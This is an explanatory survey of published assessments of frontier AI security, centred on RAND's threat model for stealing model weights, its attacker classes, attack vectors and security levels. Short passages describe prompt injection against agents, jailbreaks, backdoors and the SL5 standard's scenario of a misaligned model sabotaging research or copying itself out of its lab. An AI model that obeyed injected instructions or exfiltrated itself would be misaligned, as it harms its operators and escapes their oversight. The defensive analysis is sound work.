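# Security vulnerabilities in advanced AI: what think tanks, research institutes and consultancies have found

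## What is being assessed, and by whom

The security of advanced AI is the protection of AI systems, and of the organisations that build and run them, against people who want to steal, sabotage, manipulate or misuse them. Since 2023 research institutes, think tanks, consultancies and security firms have published assessments of where that protection is weak. Most of these assessments concern frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines these as models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing when their makers developed them. In practice they are general-purpose systems like those behind well-known chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

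### The parts of an AI system, as targets

Security specialists usually sort what can go wrong by which of three properties it breaks. Theft breaks confidentiality (secrets stay secret), tampering breaks integrity (nobody has altered the system without permission), and an outage breaks availability (the system works when someone needs it). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) adds misuse, where a user gets a model to do what its makers forbid. The US standards agency NIST published this catalogue of attacks with university and industry co-authors. Which of these problems matters most depends on the part of the system under attack.

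The assessments centre on model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a model can do. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers while the model works through enormous quantities of text and other data. The resulting file takes up terabytes. RAND chose to study the weights because they are the product of everything expensive that went into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model, by contrast, costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), according to RAND's 2024 estimate. A thief who has the file needs only the computing power to run it and the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The owner's restrictions and monitoring then no longer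 apply.

An attacker can also alter a model's weights without stealing them. *AI Integrity* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is about this danger, which includes backdoors (hidden behaviours that wait for a trigger) and "secret loyalties", where a model covertly serves somebody other than its operator. IAPS argues that integrity is neglected, while confidentiality already gets some attention and market forces take care of availability.

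Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, divides them by stage. Some improve training itself, such as the transformer, the architecture under today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training, for instance by using people's ratings of its answers to steer it. Still others make the finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights give the thief one working model at once.

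Training data is a different sort of target because much of it comes from the public internet or commercial suppliers and was never the developer's secret. The main worry is poisoning, in which an attacker plants material so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) examined generative AI component by component and judged that training data carries the greatest overall risk, because a weakness that enters there persists in every product built on the model.

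Developers train and run frontier models on specialised chips in data centres, where an intruder can walk in, cut the power, or read signals that the hardware leaks through its power use or radio emissions (a side channel). Attackers can also tamper with chips or software before delivery (a supply-chain attack). IAPS's *AI Integrity* draws on *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study of these buildings by Grunewald and Gershovich.

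Staff are also a target, and perhaps the easiest one for stealing algorithmic insights, because an employee may know the secret by heart. They can sell it, give it up under pressure, or reveal it by talking too much. Participants in a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that some of the most important insights were compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The remaining parts, the customer interface and agents, are exposed to outsiders. Customers use a model through a chat window or a connection for other software, which has to stay online, so the developer cannot block all outside access to the model. An attacker with an ordinary account can try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to break its rules, or distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model to imitate them. Agents are models with tools that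 let them browse the web, run code, or send messages. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent may follow them. The attack can damage anything the agent has access to.

### Vulnerability, threat and risk

NIST's glossary gives separate definitions for *vulnerability*, *threat* and *risk*, which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. A vulnerability, as the glossary usually defines it, is a weakness in a system, its procedures or its internal controls that someone could exploit. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through such means as unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or alteration. Risk combines the harm that such an event would cause with the likelihood that it happens.

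Suppose a laboratory keeps its model's weights on a server from which any of several hundred engineers can download them. The vulnerability is that permission. The threat is that a foreign intelligence service pressures one of the engineers into making a copy. The risk depends on how likely that is and how much damage the copy would do. The laboratory can do little about the intelligence service, but it can withdraw the permission, because RAND points out that most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights. If the laboratory had already published the same weights online, the permission would still exist, but there would be no risk of theft.

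The word "vulnerability" is partly misleading when applied to AI, because it suggests a software bug, which is typically a programmer's mistake that a patch removes. Alhajjar and colleagues identified 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and concluded that most arise from the way models learn from data, so developers can often patch them only in part. They recommend treating some of them as permanent features of the design, to be contained through monitoring and limits on use.

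The use of AI to attack other people's systems is a separate subject, with different victims and defences. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in such cyber operations. The two subjects overlap, however. Attackers could use a stolen frontier model, which is one reason to guard it, and an agent that attacks the computers hosting it is a failure of the AI system's own security.

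### How "AI security" came to mean so much

The field began with small, well-defined problems under the name of adversarial machine learning. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, begin their account with spam filters in 2004, when attackers only wanted to get junk messages marked as safe. Attacks on image classifiers followed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed the change to a picture that would most increase a network's error, and found that a change people could hardly see was enough to make the network misclassify the picture. The same altered picture also fooled a different network trained on different images, so the flaw was not specific to one model. Vassilev and colleagues cite later demonstrations outside the laboratory, in which a vision system read stop signs as speed limit signs and cars swerved into the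 oncoming lane.

With image classifiers, researchers could define the attack and how to score it. For example, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by no more than 8 steps out of 255, and the score was the classifier's accuracy. Even with such rules, the problem remains largely unsolved. Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made it harder because these rules no longer exist. An attacker can enter any text and may even be free to retrain the model, and nobody has formally defined the "harmful" output that counts as success. Companies also update their models without notice, so one team often cannot repeat another's result. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of such work may bring no meaningful progress. Their argument concerns measurement as much as defence, and it applies to many published claims that a model is "robust".

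Meanwhile the models had become worth stealing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) date this change to GPT-3 in 2020 and the general-purpose systems that followed. A compromise did limited damage when a model did one bounded job inside a larger product, such as spotting fraud, but it can do more when a model underlies a company's software development, customer service and data analysis. The weights of such a model may also represent billions of dollars of research. Researchers' attention moved from the model's inputs to everything around the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) covers data, software, the run-time environment and hardware as well as the model itself, on the ground that an attacker already inside a network will often find an ordinary cyberattack more practical than a mathematical one.

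Agents widened the term again, because an agent can be attacked and can also be a source of danger itself. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is written chiefly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Its name comes from the highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights. The standard counts a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory. The 2026 revision offers no defences specific to misaligned models, though many of its defences against foreign states would help.

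Gekker and colleagues use a single definition of "AI security" that covers the protection of weights, security standards, the containment of malicious agents, the use of AI for cyberdefence, and whether models make cyberattacks easier. They note that some people also use the term for AI's place in national security strategy. Two documents on "AI security" can therefore share almost no subject matter.

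### Who writes the assessments, who pays, and what they can see

RAND is a nonprofit whose work recurs throughout the field. Gifts from supporters paid for its study of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on operating income and philanthropic money, and state that donors have no influence over findings. For the weights study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff then at frontier AI companies and 6 government national security specialists. The interviews gave the researchers a lot of access for outsiders, though only to people's judgement and not to the companies' machines. RAND also publishes practical material, including *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which offers developers advice based on their answers to a set of questions.

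Policy think tanks, mostly donor-funded nonprofits, write for legislators and officials. They tend to work from public documents and conversations with specialists, and their political aims influence what they study. The R Street Institute's *Harnessing AI's Potential* draws on discussions in a working group on cybersecurity and AI, and weighs security against the pressure to reach the market early and the wish to keep America in the lead. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, published by the America First Policy Institute, treats weak security mainly as an obstacle that keeps federal agencies from using agents.

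The US State Department commissioned the first large assessment by Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy. Gladstone's method resembles investigative reporting and includes interviews with people inside laboratories and data centres. The large consultancies sell more to organisations that use AI than to those that build it. Booz Allen's *Securing AI*, for example, addresses businesses and agencies whose decisions increasingly depend on systems they do not fully understand.

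Security firms work most closely with the models. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests both how useful a model would be to an attacker and how well it withstands attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*. Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* reports that the company works with laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint led the investment. Irregular's own *Introducing Frontier AI Security* adds that OpenAI cites the company's evaluations in the published documentation for several models, and that the company has worked with the UK government and co-wrote the RAND study of model weights. Irregular therefore sells services to some of the companies whose security it writes about, and its staff disclose in *AI Security Priorities* that the paper's recommendations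 could enlarge the company's market.

Assessors tend to get their money and their access from the same source. Those who can test an unreleased model usually do so by agreement with its maker, while those with no commercial tie to the makers see mainly what the makers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, grades companies on their published safety policies. Neither group sees everything. Gekker and colleagues believe that only a fraction of attacks are publicly known, particularly attacks on targets as valuable as frontier models. The two groups also overlap, since many of the same people write, advise on and review the assessments.

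### Kinds of evidence

The assessments also differ in how close they come to a real attack. Threat models describe attacks that might happen. In experiments, researchers carry out attacks under conditions they choose. Incident records cover real attacks, but only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. Surveys, such as the one behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, record what organisations are willing to report about themselves.

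| Kind of evidence | What the assessors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | List likely attackers and their routes, then work out what would stop them | RAND on the theft of model weights |
| Review of standards | Compare existing rules and practice with the dangers | Grunewald and Gershovich on data centres |
| Engineering design | Specify a system meant to resist a given attacker | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* |
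| Field investigation | Visit sites and question insiders | Gladstone AI on laboratories and data centres |
| Expert panel | Ask specialists to score and rank priorities | Gekker and colleagues |
| Attack experiment | Attack a model or agent and record what happens | Irregular's tests of models' resistance to attack |
| Outside rating | Grade companies against fixed criteria | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* |
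| Incident record or survey | Collect reported events, or organisations' answers | World Economic Forum, *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* |

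## RAND's threat model for the theft of model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sets out the threat model that most later work on AI security borrows from. It sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 routes to a model's weights (attack vectors), estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each vector, and describes five levels of protection, one for each class. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scheme to algorithmic insights, listing 44 vectors.

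### Why weights, and what the study leaves out

Nevo and colleagues chose the weights partly for their value and partly because they thought a developer has a better chance of protecting weights than most of its other secrets. Many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and an engineer can leave with it memorized. Stealing the weights requires moving a lot of data, which gives the defender a chance to notice or block the transfer.

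The study does not cover the theft of architecture, training data or source code. Nor does it cover tampering with a model, taking it offline, misusing it through the ordinary customer interface, or limiting the damage after a theft. It includes prompt injection only where the injected text gets a computer to run the attacker's code, and it excludes data poisoning as such. The security levels therefore mainly describe protection against copying of the weights, and a model could meet the highest level and still contain a backdoor that someone planted through its training data.

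### How the team reached its conclusions

The 32 interviews were the main source. Of the 14 interviewees from frontier AI companies, eight were senior information security staff and six held other senior posts. Besides the six government specialists, the team spoke to six prominent figures in the security industry, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The interviewers asked which attacks AI companies overlook and which defences should come first. They also asked who else they should talk to, so the group may have grown partly by referral.

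Nevo and colleagues drew up their list of vectors from these interviews and from published sources. They included a vector on any of three grounds:

- They found evidence that somebody had carried out such an attack on a real digital system.
- A majority of the experts who commented judged the attack new but likely. Several AI-specific vectors got in this way.
- Several experts testified that real cases existed but were not public. This applied to a few advanced techniques that states use, and readers have no way to check it.

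The experts first estimated the scores, then commented on draft results in later rounds, and finally discussed them face to face in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore rough averages, or what the team calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The team disregarded views that contradicted the evidence, such as an expert's claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers that had already carried it out several times.

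### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

Operational capacity (OC) describes an operation, not the organisation behind it. The same intelligence agency can run many OC4 operations in a year and a few OC5 ones. Each class covers operations up to roughly the capability described below and includes all the capabilities of the lower classes.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
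|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access |
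| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

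The security levels (SL) correspond to these classes. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateur attempts, an SL2 system most professional opportunistic efforts, an SL3 system cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The definition of SL5 is more cautious, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

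The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a laboratory that can withstand the routine work of a major intelligence agency may still be far from SL5. Nevo and colleagues put disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs together in OC3, although the two have little in common, because defending against either takes a similar investment and the SL3 measures cover both.

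### The 38 attack vectors

Fifteen of the vectors are ordinary hacking, which the study divides into four categories. *Running unauthorised code* (four vectors) means exploiting software flaws, which may be flaws the victim has neglected to patch, known flaws without a complete patch, a single zero-day, or a stock of zero-days. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, though a patch for the flaw had existed for more than two years. *Compromising existing credentials* (four vectors) covers deceiving staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed passwords, and using one stolen login to reach further into a network. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by deceiving an employee, and got past the second identity check the same way.

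*Undermining the access control system* (four vectors) means attacking the mechanism that controls who gets in. The attacker can break its encryption, exploit flaws in its code, plant a backdoor in it, or steal a secret it depends on. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products, which gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. *Bypassing the security system altogether* (three vectors) relies on mistakes such as a wrong setting, a forgotten copy, or a neglected second way in. In 2023 an access token with overly broad permissions exposed 38 terabytes of confidential Microsoft data. For comparison, RAND estimated that some frontier models of the time were one terabyte or larger.

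Five attack vectors are specific to AI. Attackers can exploit flaws in machine-learning software, compromise that software or the chips before they reach the laboratory, or write prompts that cause an application to run code. They can also distil the model, or try to work out the weights from a large number of its answers. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover part of the weights, the embedding matrices, of several OpenAI models. The interviewees disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

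The other 18 vectors, nearly half of the list, lie largely outside the usual work of a corporate cybersecurity team. *Nontrivial access to data or networks* (three vectors) includes wiretaps, side channels, and ways into air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on such classified networks. In a side-channel experiment, researchers used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room. Many experts think the weights are too large to leak through a side channel, but a thief could use a stolen key to decrypt them.

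*Unauthorised physical access* (seven vectors) ranges from leaving an infected USB stick in a car park to sending in soldiers. The other five are walking in, accessing an employee's device elsewhere, defeating electronic locks, opening protected hardware, and armed break-ins. Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

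*Supply chain attacks* (three vectors) go through products and services the organisation uses, outside code it builds into its own, or suppliers that hold its information. For example, hackers reached the financial information of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target by first breaking into its heating and ventilation contractor.

*Human intelligence* covers five vectors: bribery or persuasion, extortion, planting a job candidate, putting pressure on the whole organisation (for instance as an investor), and access that its leaders agree to give. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, after recruiters approached her because of her views on American policy in Central America. RAND points out that recruiters do not have to say whom they work for, so an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who pretends to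 want to slow it down.

These cases show that the techniques work. But most of the victims were banks, governments and technology companies, so they provide little evidence of how often anyone has tried the techniques on a frontier laboratory's weights.

### Reading the feasibility scores

Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent.

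RAND scores the vector "finding and exploiting individual zero-days" at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for its five classes of attacker, from weakest to strongest. An amateur has at most a 20 percent chance of success, a lone professional with $10,000 has a 20 to 40 percent chance, ten professionals with $1 million, such as a criminal syndicate, have a 60 to 80 percent chance, and a state operation has more than an 80 percent chance. Zero-day prices make this pattern plausible. They run from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so the lone professional could afford only the cheapest, the syndicate could choose from a wider range, and a state can find its own zero-days.

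Other vectors have quite different profiles:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

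Nevo and colleagues asked the experts to consider whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. Military takeover scored low because few governments would accept the retaliation, even though an army could easily seize a data centre.

Each score assumes that the target is an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever defence the attack is meant to defeat. Success means getting closer to the weights, which may take several more attacks to reach. The score applies to one attempt by the most capable kind of attacker in the class, and the chance of at least one success rises with more attempts. If five OC2 attackers each had an independent 30 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

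The team's rule was to place each defence at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1. Side-channel attacks first score above 1 at OC4, and SL4 is the first level to require some shielding against them. The rule works less well for individual zero-days, which score 2 for OC2, although the independent layers of defence meant to withstand them start at SL3. The team also adjusted the levels in discussion with the experts, so the scores alone don't determine them.

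### What each level requires

Each security level builds on the one below it. At SL1 an organisation uses modern devices and ordinary cloud data centres, encrypts the weights as best it can, logs who opens them, asks for proof of identity besides a password, and installs most updates within two weeks. RAND considers these measures reliable against only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 means following good industry practice without gaps. The weights are stored on servers rather than laptops, with 256-bit encryption. Staff log in with physical security keys, which resist phishing. The security team controls or searches for stray copies of the weights, has someone on call at all hours, and brings in an outside organisation to test the system. The threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system with this much protection. By 2026 RAND thought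 most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels.

At SL3 the organisation must assume that the attacker may be an employee. It keeps the weights in a few central locations and lets nobody read them directly, except inside an isolated room or network. Everyone else works through software that makes copying difficult. At most 20 people can make copies, and each full copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive. Employees with access go through extensive screening every six months. An elite outside team attacks the system with real employee credentials and full knowledge of its design. The organisation also needs two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

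Limiting how much data can leave a secure server makes model weights harder to copy. Nevo and colleagues suggest, for example, letting researchers run any code they like on the server but giving each of them a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month. A single dishonest researcher would then need 1,000 months to remove a one-terabyte model. The team warns that a compressed or partial copy might still be useful, and advises planners to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to 100 months. An attacker who controlled 50 such accounts, the number the team gives as a possible maximum, would need two months. The study's other example, a cap on total output of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, is much safer because it would limit all 50 accounts together to less than 10 gigabytes a year. Output limits would stop working if much smaller models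 became dangerous.

At SL4 the defenders no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. They store the weights in a physically separate installation and use hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to limit its total output. They use confidential computing to protect the weights while the model runs. They wait at least 24 hours before applying any change to the code that handles the weights, so that colleagues have time to spot a malicious one. The security team has about 100 members, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level attackers, and maintains four independent layers of security. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the required security review because it relies on so much outside code.

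SL5 calls for eight layers of security. Apart from copies in public use, the weights stay on a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes can leave each month. For the public copies, Nevo and colleagues propose a tamper-proof device that holds the weights and answers requests but has no function for releasing them. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and executives and key staff get personal protection. The organisation builds its own hardware and software or gets them from exceptionally well-vetted suppliers, and it leaves a broken service offline if repairing it would break a security rule.

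### What companies should do first, and what would take years

Nevo and colleagues named eight urgent priorities and thought a company could achieve most of them within about a year. None was fully in place across the frontier companies in 2024.

- Write a security plan that addresses the theft of weights by a full range of attackers.
- Gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems.
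- Reduce the number of people who can access them.
- Make the interfaces to the model harder to use for copying.
- Set up programmes against insider threats.
- Build several layers of defence.
- Hire outside red teams that can imitate the relevant attackers.
- Adopt confidential computing.

Most of this list comes from SL3. Confidential computing belongs to SL4, and the team admitted that it was harder than the rest. The version available for AI chips in 2024 was immature and did not protect against physical attacks. The team included confidential computing because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

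Other measures might take around five years to develop and deploy, and the team doubted that companies would start on them without outside encouragement. These measures include physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, the tamper-proof device for running models, and completely isolated networks for training and research. The team avoided measures that depended on novel research, but nobody had built the device, and it was unclear how a single model could run across many such devices. The team concluded that no organisation could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

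The experts disagreed most about the most burdensome measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also had a "heated debate" about limits on output. In the SL4 example, an installation could output up to 5 percent of the model's size a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, which is some 250 words of text a second for all the customers the installation serves. A company could run several installations, but the low limit helps explain why some experts expected severe harm to legitimate use.

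### How far to trust the scores and levels

The feasibility scores are informed opinions. They are useful for ranking attack methods, and the table can alert a company that worries about zero-days to threats it has never considered, such as bribery. They are a poor basis for calculating the probability that a particular laboratory will lose its weights, because they are for an average company and success with one method is only one step in a longer attack.

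The averages also hide disagreement. The experts were deeply divided over model extraction, even though its scores of 1 for the three lower classes, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5 suggest they agreed that it is difficult. Across the whole table, they agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about spies, suppliers and physical attacks. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers and methods that worry governments most. Nevo and colleagues also give inconsistent counts. They write in one place that eight vectors are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, and in their summary that about a dozen are feasible for states but not for others, while their table shows nine.

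If the scores are wrong, Nevo and colleagues think they are more likely to be too low than too high. Advanced intruders typically go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The usual method of pricing an attack can also mislead, because a flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little. No public record exists for checking these warnings or the scores.

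RAND defines each security level by the attackers it stops, but its benchmark for each level is a list of measures. A company could take every measure listed for SL3 and still lose its weights to a criminal gang through one forgotten copy, while another company could keep the gang out with different measures. RAND calls the question of which real systems meet which level challenging and "even controversial", and says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Companies that report their own level therefore need to say whether they mean that they can stop those attackers or that they have taken the listed measures.

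Testing whether defences work also gets harder at the higher security levels. A company can imitate OC3 fairly well by hiring ten skilled attackers to try to break in over several months, but it cannot reproduce the 1,000 people, secret techniques and billion-dollar budget of OC5. The absence of any known theft is weak evidence, because good intruders can stay hidden for a long time. Evidence that a system meets SL5 therefore has to come from its design, which is probably why the definition requires a plausible claim.

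### The objection that no defence will hold against a determined state

Some interviewees told Nevo and colleagues that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. There is a good case for this view. A company earns money from a model by running it, so the weights have to be present, in usable form, on many machines that answer requests from strangers. An attacker needs only one route that the defenders have left open, and has years to find it. Strictly enforcing security rules does not help against an attack that the people who wrote them never imagined.

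Another part of the objection is that SL5 could fail for commercial reasons, even if its design is sound. Its isolation requirements and supplier restrictions would slow a company down so much that the company might well reject them, adopt something weaker, and describe the result as equivalent.

RAND's own material supports much of this. In the feasibility table, an OC5 attacker has a better than 80 percent chance of success with 20 of the 38 attack vectors, although the victim has only SL1 protection. US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme have suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

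Part of the reply is that the objection overstates the goal of SL5, which is to stop most top-priority operations. Even the strongest states run only a handful of these, and a laboratory at SL4 would already force a state to use one of them to steal its model. Delay also has some value, since weights that take years to smuggle out may be obsolete when they arrive.

The technical part of the reply relies on a precedent from certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Much of the internet depends on their secret keys every day. They can keep such a key inside special hardware that uses it without revealing it, and the proposed device would do the same with model weights. This hardware prevents copying, but it does not prevent misuse by someone who has reached the controls. In 2011 an intruder got into the account of a reseller for one authority, Comodo,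 and gained the ability to issue false certificates. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that their device would not prevent this kind of misuse either.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about what is possible now. It describes data centres that operators could build with proven technology to run finished models, as long as they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those conditions may suit national security work, but they would be hard to meet for a public chatbot that changes every few weeks. The objection therefore remains strongest for the commercial products that most frontier laboratories sell. If it holds for those products, companies and governments also need plans for responding to a theft, a subject that *Securing AI Model Weights* calls important but leaves outside its scope.

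## Threat models for research secrets and for evaluators' access

Two studies from 2026 apply threat modelling to targets other than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked how a laboratory could keep its algorithmic insights secret. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, looked at the outsiders whom laboratories allow to test their models. Secrecy and thorough testing conflict, because showing testers more makes a laboratory's secrets harder to protect.

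### Why know-how is harder to guard than a large file

Many defences for weights rely on the file being large. A training trick may fit in a few lines of code, and copies of it end up on laptops, in chat messages and slides, and in the memory of everyone who has used it. An output quota of 1 gigabyte a month would delay the theft of weights for years but would not stop a thief from taking the trick on the first day.

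Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that determine how exposed an insight is: its size and complexity, the number of people who need it for their work, the places where it exists, and how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. Two more affect how much a thief would want it: whether it works on other models and how long it will stay ahead of competitors' own discoveries. They saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer is simple enough to explain in conversation, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

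### Forty-four ways to learn a secret

The study keeps the nine categories of attack from RAND's work on weights, but the number of vectors in each has changed.

| Category | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights | Vectors RAND counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | |
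| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Poisoning a model so that it later leaks insights |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Former employees; elicitation (drawing secrets out in friendly conversation) |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Surveillance from outside a building; surveillance from inside |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen) |
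| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | |

The first four categories, which cover ordinary hacking, fall from 15 vectors to 10, while human intelligence, surveillance and physical access together rise from 15 to 25. These counts partly reflect how finely RAND divided each list. RAND describes the 38 vectors that are not new as inherited from the weights study, but some of them, such as seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, were not listed separately there.

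Many of the added attacks need little skill. In an experiment published in 2016, authorised snoopers at 46 companies in eight countries tried to get sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about half the time in under 15 minutes. Surveillance from inside a building takes more preparation. In 2004 Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Either method would be nearly useless for copying weights, but looking at a whiteboard for a few minutes may be enough to steal an insight.

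Coding assistants are a newer problem. An assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest code from a project the user has no permission to see. In 2025 researchers used prompt injection to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code from private repositories.

The experts RAND consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, gullible staff and compromised outside software. Their biggest concern was human intelligence, which includes getting secrets from employees who talk too freely at conferences and parties. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet, and the team also held eight longer interviews. Only one participant listed expertise in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge attacks than the effects of defences on research.

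Readers can't check these scores as they can check the scores for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer to an appendix for the full results, but that appendix covers a different subject. They also describe the experts' ratings as yes-or-no in one chapter and as a 1-to-5 scale in another.

### One training recipe at five levels of protection

The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Each adds measures to the corresponding level for weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving employees access only to the groups they need for their work.

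RAND illustrates this with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr Chen, who selects training data on a different team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into one of those employees' accounts gets a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

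At ISL1 the company has ordinary good security. It encrypts and logs its messages, and staff need more than a password to log in. But every employee can open the training team's files, so one stolen login would expose them. At ISL2 only the training team and people with a specific need can open them. Dr Chen asks her manager, who asks the team's leader, who sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, since she doesn't need the recipe itself. This relies on managers' judgement, and no software enforces it.

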